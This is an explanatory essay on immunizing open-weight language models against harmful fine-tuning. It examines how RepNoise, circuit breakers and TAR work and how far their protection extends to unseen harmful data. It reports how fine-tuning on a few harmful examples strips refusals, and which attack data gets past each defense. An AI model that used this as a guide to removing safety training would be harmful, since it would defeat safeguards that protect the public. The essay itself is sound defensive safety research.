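# How far representation-level immunization depends on the harmful data used to train it

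## How representation noising learns from harmful examples

A large language model is a computer program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the program on text. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them. Anyone who downloads a published, or open-weight, model can run it, inspect it and fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually on a small dataset chosen for one purpose. Fine-tuning is much of the appeal of open weights, because a hospital or a game studio can adapt a general model to its own work for a tiny fraction of the cost of building one.

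Before release, developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Harmful fine-tuning can undo this by training the released model further on harmful examples, and a few examples can be enough. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on 10 to 100 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. The models were Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI's customers could fine-tune through a paid service without seeing the weights. Both lost most of their refusals. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of test instructions that got a fully harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4, from 1.8% to 88.8%. The retrained models also complied with harmful instructions quite unlike those in the training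 examples. It is an open question whether a defense trained on many harmful examples also generalizes beyond them.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen its customers' data, but a developer who has published a model's weights can't, so any protection has to be built into the model before release. Immunization is an attempt to do this by changing the model so that harmful fine-tuning fails or takes more resources, while harmless fine-tuning still works. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposed an immunization method called RepNoise, which trains the model on harmful examples and pushes its representations of them towards random noise. Representations are the activations inside a model's layers as it processes a text. Most of the paper's experiments used Llama-2-7b-Chat, a 2023 model.

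### Four conditions for an immunized model

The attacker has a harmful dataset D of prompts and the answers the attacker wants. Fine-tuning on D adjusts the model's weights step by step to make those answers more probable. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness and a threshold, and the attack succeeds once the model scores above the threshold. Because every step takes computing time, Rosati and colleagues measure the attacker's effort in training steps. They consider a defense viable if success takes more steps than the attacker has the computing time to run.

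The representation noising paper lists four conditions for immunization, taken from an earlier paper by the same group, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). One of these, resistance, requires that the smallest number of training steps needed for a successful attack be as large as possible. The earlier paper distinguishes strong resistance, where no number of steps is enough, from weak resistance, where an attack can succeed but only by exceeding the attacker's budget. It recommends setting the harmfulness threshold at the level of the original, refusing model. A laxer standard requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. This standard can help set early research goals on hard datasets, but the earlier paper does not accept it as a defense.

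Stability means that the defended model, before anyone attacks it, performs about as well as the original on ordinary tasks. Trainability means that people can still fine-tune it on harmless data, with similar results in a similar number of steps. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* treats trainability as optional, because a model that nobody can train is safe from harmful training. The argument for keeping it is that if a defense blocks harmless uses, people with harmless purposes will try to remove it.

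That leaves generalization. Defenders will hardly ever hold the attacker's exact examples, so the protection has to extend to examples they did not use. Formally, take two subsets A and B of the harmful dataset D that have no example in common:

A ⊂ D, B ⊂ D, A ∩ B = ∅

A defense procedure that uses only A, the harmful part of the defense data, should produce a model that resists harmful fine-tuning on B, the attack data.

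Both subsets come from the same dataset, D. A defender could fairly test the condition as written by shuffling a dataset, splitting it in half, training on one half and attacking with the other. The condition does not cover an attacker who uses a different dataset. Rosati and colleagues introduce D as the dataset a given attacker trains on, and their main test of generalization uses a single named dataset as D. If D instead stood for all the harmful text in the world, the condition would be extremely strong but impossible to test.

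*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, the earlier paper, uses the same formula, which also doesn't specify whether A and B come from the same domain, but its text distinguishes the two cases. Generalization is in-domain when A and B come from one domain, for example two non-overlapping samples of toxic text. It is cross-domain when they come from different domains, for example when the defense is trained on toxic text and the attack uses harmful questions and answers. The paper warns that in-domain protection may be too weak for a defender who worries about many types of harm with little overlap. The RepNoise paper leaves this distinction out of its condition, although its experiments return to it. So the claim that RepNoise fulfills all four conditions can be correct without showing how well it works on data other than the paper's own.

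### Three datasets and a score

Nearly all the evidence on RepNoise comes from three collections of harmful text. One is *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which has 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs and covers 14 types of harm, such as animal abuse, privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. The questions come from earlier collections of hostile prompts, and the answers come from Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training. Crowdworkers judged each pair as a whole, so a harmful question with a harmless answer counts as safe.

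*DecodingTrust* (2023), a benchmark for the trustworthiness of GPT models, tests toxicity by having the model continue 1,200 toxic and 1,200 nontoxic text openings from an older collection, RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective API, an automated detector of toxic language, scores the continuations.

The RepNoise paper uses the test set of Qi and colleagues, which it calls HEx-PHI. The set contains 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. It does not include answers, so anyone who wants to train on it has to supply them.

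Three terms describe how far apart these sources are. A held-out category is a type of harm from the same dataset that was left out of the defense data, such as the privacy questions in BeaverTails when the defender trained on other types. A cross-dataset shift is a change of source with a similar task, such as attacking a model with HEx-PHI when its defense data came from BeaverTails. A cross-domain shift also changes the task, such as attacking that model with the DecodingTrust openings, where it continues a toxic text instead of answering a question.

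*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* gives testing on a left-out BeaverTails category as an example of a milder form of cross-domain generalization, whereas Rosati and colleagues later class the same kind of test as in-distribution. The later label fits the data better because leaving out one category does not remove everything that resembles it. A BeaverTails pair can belong to several categories at once, and Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between the labels for discrimination and for hate speech. HEx-PHI is also related to BeaverTails, since part of each comes from the same collection of hostile prompts, which Anthropic published in 2022. HEx-PHI differs in its formatting, its other sources and a few categories, such as malware, that BeaverTails lacks.

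The usual measure for question answering is the harmfulness score, a classifier's average rating of a model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Rosati and colleagues trained a small classifier on the BeaverTails labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 would mean no errors against the human labels. After each attack, they used it to rate the model's answers to BeaverTails questions outside the model's training data. Llama-2-7b-Chat scores 0.05 before any attack and 0.73 after a strong one.

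The classifier's scores agreed fairly well with those of a GPT-4-class model given written grading instructions (a rank correlation of 0.77 on the same answers). They agreed less with Perspective API's scores (0.42) and hardly at all with those of OpenAI's moderation tool (0.17), probably because both tools look for toxic wording, which a harmful answer such as instructions for a theft may not contain. The toxicity experiments are about wording, so they use Perspective API's scores directly.

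However, a model may score low either because it kept refusing or because the attack left it producing gibberish, which the classifier also rates as harmless. Rosati and colleagues mark scores of 0.00 with an asterisk in one of their tables for this reason.

### The loss, term by term

RepNoise is a round of fine-tuning that the defender runs before release. For BeaverTails, it makes one pass through 10,000 paired examples, each consisting of a harmful question, a harmful answer, and a safe answer written by the original chat model. At each step, the training program takes a batch of eight pairs, computes a single number called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it.

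The program first compares the two texts in each pair and marks the tokens (words or pieces of words) they share, which are mostly the question. It then masks these tokens out of the harmful side of the calculation. Without the mask, training would also scramble the activations on the question, which the model needs to recognize and refuse a harmful request.

The harmless loss, S, is the ordinary training loss of a language model, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Lowering it on the safe texts keeps the model fluent and keeps it refusing. In the BeaverTails runs, the safe texts are refusals and warnings in reply to harmful questions, so harmful prompts are used in calculating this loss too.

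The program then performs gradient ascent on the harmful answers, which raises the loss that ordinary fine-tuning would lower and so makes those answers less probable. Llama-2-7b-Chat has 32 layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Normally only the last layer feeds the output head, the matrix that turns activations into a probability for every possible next token. RepNoise applies the head to every layer's activations to get a harmful loss H for each layer, and raises them all. If training raised only the final loss, the harmful answer could remain predictable from the layers below, and an attacker's fine-tuning could quickly bring it back.

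Each layer adds its contribution to a running total. The program takes the activations just before this addition, when they still contain what is particular to the layer. After the addition, they look much like those of the previous layer.

Because a loss has no upper limit, ascent can increase the harmful loss until it outweighs every other term and training mostly damages the model. Rosati and colleagues therefore take the logarithm of the average harmful loss, H. The slope of log H equals the slope of H divided by H, so ascent has less effect as the harmful answer becomes less probable. At a harmful loss of 40, the same slope of H has a tenth of the effect it has at 4.

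The noise term, N, acts on the activations directly. For each layer the program draws random vectors from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve around zero in every dimension, and measures how far the activations on the harmful answer are from looking like another such draw. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a similarity function k that is close to 1 for neighboring points and close to 0 for distant ones:

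MMD² = (average k within the activations) + (average k within the noise) − 2 × (average k between the two)

When both sets follow the same distribution, points resemble each other across the sets as much as within them, and the result is near zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one activation takes the values 3.0 and 3.2 on two harmful answers and that the noise draws are −0.5 and 0.7. With k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), and with each point also compared to itself, MMD² comes to 1.67. If training moved the two activations to −0.4 and 1.0, it would fall to 0.02. (The paper's derivation uses a different measure, the KL divergence. To compute that, the defender would have to know the full distribution of harmful activations, whereas MMD needs only samples.)

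The reasoning behind the noise is information-theoretic. If activations are statistically independent of a harmful text, later layers cannot use them to predict how the text continues. Rosati and colleagues argue that an attacker's training is then less likely to recover a harmful model.

Put together, with the averages running over all layers, the loss is

loss = S + β × average(N) − α × log(average(H))

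This is the version in the paper's Algorithm 1. Equation 5 swaps the two weights, putting α on the noise and β on the ascent. The algorithm is probably more reliable, since β also controls the noising in the paper's description of its tuning experiments. The difference matters because the BeaverTails runs used α = 1 and β = 0.001.

| Part of the calculation | Text that enters it | Effect of training |
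| --- | --- | --- |
| Mask | The question with both answers | Spares the tokens that the two texts share |
| Harmless loss, S | The question with its safe answer | Makes the safe answer more probable |
| Ascent, H | The harmful answer | Makes the harmful answer less probable at every layer |
| Noise, N | The harmful answer | Moves its activations towards random noise |

Here is one complete step for a single pair, again with invented numbers and with a model of only two layers.

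| | Before the step | After the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| H in the two layers | 6.0 and 2.0, average 4.0 | 6.4 and 2.4, average 4.4 |
| N in the two layers | 1.67 and 1.33, average 1.50 | 1.60 and 1.30, average 1.45 |
| Loss | 1.20 + 0.0015 − 1.386 = −0.185 | 1.19 + 0.00145 − 1.482 = −0.290 |

The loss is negative, which is not a problem because only its direction of change matters. It fell by about 0.105, of which the ascent term accounts for 0.095, the harmless loss for 0.010, and the noise term for 0.00005. A term's share of the drop is a poor guide to its influence, because the weights move according to each term's slope. In a real model, the noise term also covers thousands of activations per token in each of 32 layers. Testing whether the noise term is needed therefore requires removing it.

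### What happens without each part

Rosati and colleagues ran that test for every part of the method. They attacked the defended model by fine-tuning it on either 1,000 or 10,000 harmful BeaverTails examples at one of three learning rates, which set how far the weights move per step. In the main experiments, the defender had trained on the same examples the attacker used, which is the best case for a defense. The table gives harmfulness scores after the mildest of the six attacks and after the two at the highest learning rate.

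| Version of the defense | Lowest rate, 1,000 examples | Highest rate, 1,000 examples | Highest rate, 10,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Full RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise without the ascent term | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| RepNoise without the mask | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| RepNoise without layer-wise ascent | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
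| Further training on refusals | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

(In the original tables the rows for the reduced versions carry the label "w" or "w/", which looks like "with". The captions and the discussion show that they report removals.)

Without the noise term, the defense still stops a mild attack but fails against a heavy one, so the term matters despite its small weight, especially when an attacker has plenty of data. Removing the ascent term is worse than having no defense, at least under the mildest attack, where the score rises from 0.47 with no defense to 0.77 without the term. Rosati and colleagues suspect that noise alone removes surplus detail from the activations without reducing how well they predict the harmful answer, and that this makes the activations easier to learn from.

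The results without the mask are erratic. Two mid-range attacks not shown in the table brought that version to 0.68 and 0.67, and a third left it at 0.00. Some of this variation may be chance, because each figure comes from a single run and the method is sensitive to the random seed. The paper's explanation is that, without a mask, the program makes the shared question more probable in the safe text and less probable in the harmful text at the same time.

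RepNoise works at every layer, but Rosati and colleagues also trained it with some layers held fixed and then attacked the model. With the top layers fixed, from the 20th up, the defense held almost as well as before, scoring 0.10 after the mildest attack. With the middle layers fixed, it still withstood that attack (0.13) but scored 0.55 when the attacker used 10,000 examples at the same learning rate. With the first ten layers fixed, it failed completely, at 0.73. The protection evidently depends on changes to the layers close to the input. A simpler defense, which combines the harmless loss with ordinary gradient ascent and has no noise term, changes mostly the last layers, and it withstood only the weaker attacks.

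The method also needs a model that already refuses harmful requests. When Rosati and colleagues applied it to the plain Llama 2 model, which has had no safety training, the harmful examples made the model less harmful at first but gave it almost no resistance to attack. Its harmfulness score dropped from 0.58 to 0.08, then rose to 0.73 after an attack with 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate, compared with 0.74 for the same model without RepNoise.

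The last row of the table shows roughly what remains of RepNoise if the defender has no harmful answers. The ascent and noise terms both drop out, the mask has nothing to compare, and only the harmless loss is left, which amounts to more training on refusals. Rosati and colleagues tested this kind of training, using refusals to 10,000 unsafe BeaverTails questions. The training gave no resistance to any of the six attacks, even though the defender used questions from the same dataset as the attacker.

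## The view that a broad enough harmful corpus is sufficient

One view is that a broad enough collection of harmful answers is sufficient for immunization. A defender who can't get the attacker's exact examples might still gather examples of every kind of harm worth preventing. Those would be enough if protection spreads from each example to others like it.

Rosati and colleagues argue for this view in an appendix, after reporting that a model defended with BeaverTails could still learn to continue toxic text. They don't find this surprising or consider it a major limitation, because neural methods are generally expected to do poorly outside the domain of their training data. On this view, defenders should do what is usual in machine learning and train on the missing data, which means collecting comprehensive samples from every domain they want to protect. Two of the paper's results give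 some support to this. RepNoise failed against HEx-PHI until the defender added 230 HEx-PHI examples, and larger defense sets generally protected better than small ones.

A similar argument appears in research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that a defense acting on the representations of harmful output only has to cover a well-defined set of outputs, not every prompt that might produce them. For example, a request for burglary instructions can be worded in countless ways, but the instructions themselves have a lot in common.

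Rosati and colleagues are less confident in their limitations section, where they write that defenders are unlikely to have samples that overlap much with the attacker's. Whether a broad corpus is sufficient therefore depends on how much overlap the defense needs.

### Attacks with examples the defender had not used

The main RepNoise results don't test this view, because the defender and the attacker trained on the same examples, which is the best case for a defense. This was true of both the BeaverTails and toxicity experiments, including the rival defenses compared in them. Only the questions used for scoring were new to the model. A defense that had only memorized 10,000 harmful answers might have done just as well.

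Rosati and colleagues therefore ran two further tests on BeaverTails. In the first, which they call "Half", the defender trained on 5,000 randomly selected examples and the attacker used 5,000 others. In the second, they withheld five types of harm (crime, privacy, toxic language, violence and sexually explicit content) from the defense data and attacked with 1,000 examples of a withheld type. The table gives harmfulness scores after attacks at the three learning rates used in the main experiments, ordered from the lowest rate to the highest.

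| Attack data | No defense | RepNoise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crime | 0.49, 0.76, 0.77 | 0.08, 0.10, 0.13 |
| Privacy | 0.51, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.05, 0.09, 0.12 |
| Toxic language | 0.40, 0.76, 0.80 | 0.06, 0.10, 0.12 |
| Violence | 0.52, 0.75, 0.74 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.14 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.53, 0.81, 0.76 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Unseen half | 0.35, 0.76, 0.74 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.10 |

On the withheld types, the defended model scored between 0.00 and 0.14, and the undefended one between 0.40 and 0.81. At the highest learning rate, the five defended scores average 0.10, compared with 0.11 when the defender had the attacker's own 1,000 examples. Memorization can't explain these results, and they are the best evidence that a defender doesn't need the attacker's exact data.

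The category attacks were fairly light, though. RepNoise without its noise term resisted attacks with 1,000 examples far better than attacks with 10,000, so a small attack can miss a weakness that a large one exposes. The "Half" test is somewhat reassuring because it used 5,000 examples. The zeros for sexually explicit content are hard to interpret because they may reflect gibberish rather than refusals.

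It is also unclear from the paper whether the defender withheld all five types together or one at a time. Withholding one at a time would be the easier test, because the defense data would still include the other four.

### What the withheld types shared with the defense data

These attacks are still in-distribution, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge, and the overlap is considerable.

| Shared feature | Details |
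| --- | --- |
| Source of the questions | Earlier collections of hostile prompts, from which the dataset's makers took the opening question of each conversation |
| Style of the questions | Short and provocative, about 14 words on average |
| Writer of the harmful answers | Alpaca-7B |
| Writer of the safe answers | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
| Scoring classifier | A small model trained on BeaverTails labels for all types of harm |

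The classifier is probably the least worrying of these. It clearly recognizes harmful answers of the withheld types, since it scored the undefended model as high as 0.81, and it rated both models in the same way.

A bigger problem is that the same model, Alpaca-7B, wrote the answers in every category. Fine-tuning trains a model to predict an answer token by token, so the model learns the style of the answers along with their content. If RepNoise mainly disrupted the representations of answers that read like Alpaca-7B complying with a hostile question, it would block all 14 types of harm in BeaverTails, including any that the defender had withheld, without having learned much about harm in general. The category test would give the same result if RepNoise had learned about harm in general. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the type of harm the same and change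 the source of the text.

The types also overlap, since a single BeaverTails example can carry several harm labels. Ji and colleagues report an overlap between discrimination and hate speech, and a notable correlation between violence and non-violent unethical behavior. They explain that the violence category also covers incitement and detailed help with crimes that need no physical force. They list the overlap between categories among the dataset's limitations.

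How much this matters for the withheld types depends on how the defender removed them. If the defender dropped every example that carried the withheld label, few direct examples would remain. If the defender sorted examples by one main label each, a question about a violent robbery could stay in the defense data under "crime" while violence was supposedly absent. Rosati and colleagues' description of the test does not specify which rule they used. Even the first rule would rely on crowdworkers having labeled the examples correctly, and in the larger release of BeaverTails they agreed only about 82% of the time on the simpler question of whether an example was safe.

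The "Half" test probably has its own data leak, with some questions appearing in both the defense and attack data, paired with different answers. BeaverTails has 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs but only 16,851 distinct questions, or about six answers per question. After filtering, Rosati and colleagues had 18,106 paired examples for both defense and attack, so at least 1,255 of them must repeat a question from another example. Keeping each question on one side of the split would have prevented the overlap, but they do not mention doing so.

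This doesn't invalidate the results, which satisfy the paper's generalization condition. But a broad corpus is sufficient only if the defense also works against an attacker who chooses a different dataset. BeaverTails is broad in topic, with fourteen types of harm, but its harmful answers all come from one model.

Later work suggests that breadth of source matters. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a defender can collect only a finite sample of a harmful capability, and that a test close to the defender's setup hides any overfitting to that sample. They replaced the defender's data with independently collected data for the same capability, and in other experiments changed the attacker's training method or starting weights. These changes substantially weakened the protection across four immunization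 methods, and in many cases the immunized model relearned the capability nearly as well as an unprotected one. Most of the experiments used image generators and image classifiers, with some on language models, and RepNoise was not among the four methods. The evidence about RepNoise is therefore indirect, but it bears on a question the category test leaves open, which is whether protection holds against harmful data from a different source.

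Newer methods for language models still start from a sample of harmful data. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, try to flatten the harmful loss around the released weights so that each step of harmful training achieves little. They use batches of harmful examples supplied by the defender, so it is unclear whether the loss is equally flat for examples from other sources.

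### Transfer between types of harm in circuit breakers

Circuit breakers also alter representations, but they defend against a different attacker, one who tries to get a harmful answer with a clever prompt, or by tampering with the model's inputs or activations while it runs, without changing the weights. Zou and colleagues train the model so that its representations of harmful text point in a direction unrelated to the original ones. The model then tends to break off or produce nonsense when it starts on a harmful answer. Training on a second dataset of ordinary conversations and refusals keeps the rest of its behavior intact.

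The main test in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) is harder in one respect than the BeaverTails category test, because the training and test requests come from different sources. The researchers had an uncensored language model write harmful requests and answers across many categories. They removed examples worded much like requests in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests and jailbreak methods, and then tested the trained model on HarmBench. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, originally complied with an average of 38.1% of requests across plain requests and nine kinds of attack. Circuit breakers reduced this to 3.8%. That is roughly the result one would expect if a broad corpus were sufficient, although the researchers chose their training settings using HarmBench's validation cases. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024)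 presents evidence that the original paper may overestimate robustness to attacks on the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token.

Zou and colleagues then tested transfer between types of harm. They split the training data into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and attacked every model with requests from all six, averaging the results over six kinds of attack. Each model resisted attacks well in its own category. In other categories, its resistance depended largely on how close the category was to the training data. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, protected against more of the others than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. In the same experiment on Mistral-7B, however, protection was relatively robust to a change of category.

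This supports the view in part, because breadth helped and some protection extended across categories. But if transfer depends on how close the categories are, a defender can't assume that training on a handful of them will protect against the rest. The difference between Llama and Mistral also suggests that the breadth needed varies by model.

The result also doesn't extend to fine-tuning. When a team that included six of the circuit-breaker paper's authors fine-tuned the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful conversations, the jailbreak success rate rose from 1.4% to 84.8%. The ordinary model reached 72.5% after the same fine-tuning.

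### Unseen attack data in TAR

Those figures come from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a defense called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). During training, the defender repeatedly simulates up to 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how well the attacked model still resists, and adjusts the original weights to improve that resistance. The version for hazardous knowledge first pushes the representations of hazardous text towards random vectors, much like RepNoise's noise term.

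That version aims to keep dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity out of a model. The test uses multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%. In biology, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each. With only the initial random-vector step and no rehearsed attacks, the model scored 61.6%, so most of the protection came from the rehearsal.

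For biology, the rehearsed attacks used a filtered part of the Pile (a large public text collection) and a dataset from the Camel AI project. Two of the 26 test attacks used a third collection of hazardous biology text that the defender had not trained on. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was significantly more robust than earlier methods, including against attacks with completely held-out data. This result, for a shift between datasets within one subject, favors the view that broad coverage of a domain protects against other data from it.

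The 35.2% average is little help in judging that claim because only two of the 26 attacks used unseen data. Even if both had restored the model to 70.5%, an average of about 32% on the other 24 would have produced the same overall figure. For chemistry and cybersecurity, the researchers could not obtain a held-out dataset of equal quality and left those attacks out, so the good averages in these subjects (27.1% and 28.6%) don't measure protection against unseen hazardous text. The protection also reduced accuracy on unrelated knowledge questions, from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biology experiment.

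The proposed remedy also worked during TAR's development, but only after someone had discovered what the training was missing. Early versions failed against attacks that combined harmless and hazardous training text. Once the defender added a short attack of this kind to the rehearsals, the model's score after the longer test versions fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

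The other version of TAR protects refusals, which makes it the closer comparison with RepNoise. The rehearsed attacks used unsafe answers from a dataset that Anthropic published. To test each model, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned it in five ways on Toxic-DPO, a separate collection of 541 conversations in which the assistant complies with harmful instructions. They then measured how often HarmBench jailbreaks succeeded.

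| Model | Jailbreaks succeeding before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on Toxic-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| The same model with TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% |
| The same model with circuit breakers | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama 2 7B with RepNoise | 18.8% | 74.5% |

Here TAR reduced the success rate after an attack by less than nine percentage points, and it made the model easier to jailbreak before the attack. RepNoise did no better than an undefended model, but the comparison is loose because RepNoise was tested on the older Llama 2 and the table has no results for an undefended Llama 2.

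TAR therefore did much better with biology than with refusals. The two versions differ in several ways, including the loss function and the length of training (750 rounds for biology and 100 for refusals), so the data may not be the reason. Still, hazardous biology is a fairly compact subject with a recognizable vocabulary, and two sources may cover much of it. Harmful requests can be about almost anything, from forged prescriptions to blackmail. A broad corpus is a more realistic goal for a defender who wants to keep one body of knowledge out of a model than for one who wants the model to keep refusing every kind of harmful request.

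## The view that protection stops where the defense data stops

Another view is that immunization protects a model against text resembling the defense data and does little against anything else. If so, the range of topics in a dataset matters less than where its text comes from, because an attacker can choose a dataset the defender never saw. Some of the best evidence is in an appendix to the paper that introduced RepNoise, where Rosati and colleagues took the attack data from a different source than the defense data and, in one experiment, changed the task as well. Most of the protection disappeared, and they concluded that RepNoise works only when the defense samples come from the same domain as the attack data.

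### From questions to toxic text and back

The larger shift was between question answering and toxic text continuation. Rosati and colleagues trained one defended model on BeaverTails and another on DecodingTrust, then attacked the models with both kinds of data. The table gives scores before the attack and after attacks at the three learning rates used in the main experiments.

| Attack data | Defense data | Before attack | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
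| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DecodingTrust (toxic text) | None | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| DecodingTrust (toxic text) | DecodingTrust | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| DecodingTrust (toxic text) | BeaverTails | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| BeaverTails (questions) | None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails (questions) | BeaverTails | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| BeaverTails (questions) | DecodingTrust | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

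Each attack has its own scoring tool, so scores are comparable only within an attack. The rows with matching data are again a best case, because the defender had trained on the same examples the attacker used (certainly for DecodingTrust and probably for BeaverTails).

The BeaverTails defense gave almost no protection against the toxic-text attack. At the two higher rates, the defended model scored within 0.09 of the undefended one. At the lowest rate, it did worse than the undefended model, scoring 0.63 against 0.40. A test before the attack would not have revealed the problem, since the model then scored 0.15, slightly better than the one defended with toxic text.

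For toxic text, the BeaverTails defense may have amounted to extra training on refusals, which could explain the 0.63. Its ascent and noise terms acted on harmful answers to questions. If those changes didn't carry over to toxic continuations, only the effect of the harmless loss remained. In the main BeaverTails experiments, extra refusal training also did worse than no defense against the mildest attack. This explanation is a guess, and chance could account for some of the difference.

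Protection carried over better in the other direction. The model defended with toxic text from DecodingTrust fully withstood the weakest BeaverTails attack (0.05, compared with 0.47 for no defense). It kept some protection at the middle rate (0.43 versus 0.73) and lost most of it at the highest (0.64 versus 0.74). This fits poorly with the idea that protection depends on covering a wide range of topics. The DecodingTrust defense used only 351 pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations, while the BeaverTails defense used 10,000 pairs.

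However, the two defenses also had different settings. Rosati and colleagues made four passes through the toxic text but only one through BeaverTails. They also weighted the loss terms differently, with β set to 4 for toxic text and 0.001 for BeaverTails. So the DecodingTrust defense may have transferred better simply because it changed the model more. Testing whether toxic text is better defense data would require running both defenses with the same weights and the same number of examples.

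### A new source of harmful questions

Training on questions doesn't protect against toxic continuations, which a defender might accept because continuation is a different task. The HEx-PHI result is harder to accept because HEx-PHI also consists of harmful requests, many on the same topics as BeaverTails.

HEx-PHI has no answers, so Rosati and colleagues used Llama-2-7b-Chat to generate refusals and a copy they had already fine-tuned on BeaverTails to generate harmful answers. They checked both sets by hand, then attacked defended models with 100 examples at a time.

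| Defense data | Attack data | Harmfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | 100 BeaverTails examples | 0.06 |
| BeaverTails | 100 HEx-PHI examples | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails, then 230 other HEx-PHI examples | 100 HEx-PHI examples | 0.01 |

A score of 0.74 is about where undefended models end up after a strong attack, so little or nothing remained of the protection.

RepNoise's failure on HEx-PHI is evidence against the idea that it succeeded on withheld BeaverTails categories by disrupting a particular style of compliant answer. A Llama model fine-tuned to comply using BeaverTails wrote the harmful HEx-PHI answers, so their style was presumably close to that of the defense data. The questions, their formatting and the few new categories are therefore likelier causes of the failure, although the Llama model may have kept some of its original style.

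The comparison with the 0.06 in the first row is weaker than it looks. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues attacked the undefended model with 100 BeaverTails examples, using Qi and colleagues' settings, and its score rose only from 0.04 to 0.06. A footnote links that attack to the HEx-PHI experiment. If the settings were the same, an undefended model would also have scored 0.06 in the first row, so that score isn't evidence that the defense worked. The defense failed against HEx-PHI either way, but some of the gap between 0.06 and 0.74 could come from HEx-PHI being more potent attack data. The paper gives no score for an undefended model after the HEx-PHI attack.

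The repair in the last row supports both views. Those who favor a broad corpus can argue that the gap was one of coverage, since adding only 230 examples, none of them used in the attack, cut the score from 0.74 to 0.01. Those who think protection stays tied to its data can argue that 10,000 examples of harmful questions and answers did not cover a similar dataset, and that the repair required more examples from the same dataset the attacker used. The 230 examples and the attacker's 100 make up all of HEx-PHI. A defender can't apply this repair to copies of a published model that people have already downloaded, so the defender has to know which source is missing before publishing.

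Attacking the repaired model with a third collection of harmful questions would help decide between these readings. Testing whether the repaired model still works would also be useful, because a model that produces gibberish scores near zero too. The defender used a learning rate 15 times that of the original BeaverTails defense, which makes damage more likely. Rosati and colleagues' account of the repair includes no measure of fluency or of performance on harmless tasks.

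Attack data can also lie outside the defense data because it contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues had found that training on a few examples of an unconditionally obedient assistant, or on a large set of ordinary instructions, could weaken a model's refusals. Rosati and colleagues repeated both attacks, with GPT-4 rating the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. After training on the obedient examples, the undefended model's score rose from 1.02 to 4.2 and the RepNoise model's from 1.03 to 3.4. After training on ordinary instructions, the undefended model's score rose to 1.68 and the RepNoise model's to 2.13. These scores suggest a modest benefit against the first attack and none against the second, although Rosati and colleagues describe the defense as successful against both.

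### Why the loss could tie protection to its data

Protection might be this narrow because of how the RepNoise loss is built. The ascent and noise terms depend only on the harmful answers in the defense data, and the harmless loss trains the model to keep its other behavior. No term rewards any change on harmful text that the defender never sampled, so the representations of that text become noise only if the changes made for the sampled text happen to spread to it.

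A simplified model of one layer shows what the spread depends on. Suppose the layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights. A training step on one text adjusts the weights in proportion to x and to g, the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The output for another text, with input x′, then changes by

change in output = −η (x · x′) g

where η is the learning rate and x · x′ measures how much the two inputs overlap. If x · x is 10 and x · x′ is 9, the second text's activations move nine tenths as far as the first's. If x · x′ is 1, they move a tenth as far. Over thousands of steps, the harmless loss also counteracts changes that spread to the safe texts. What remains is mostly tied to features that the sampled harmful answers have and the safe texts lack.

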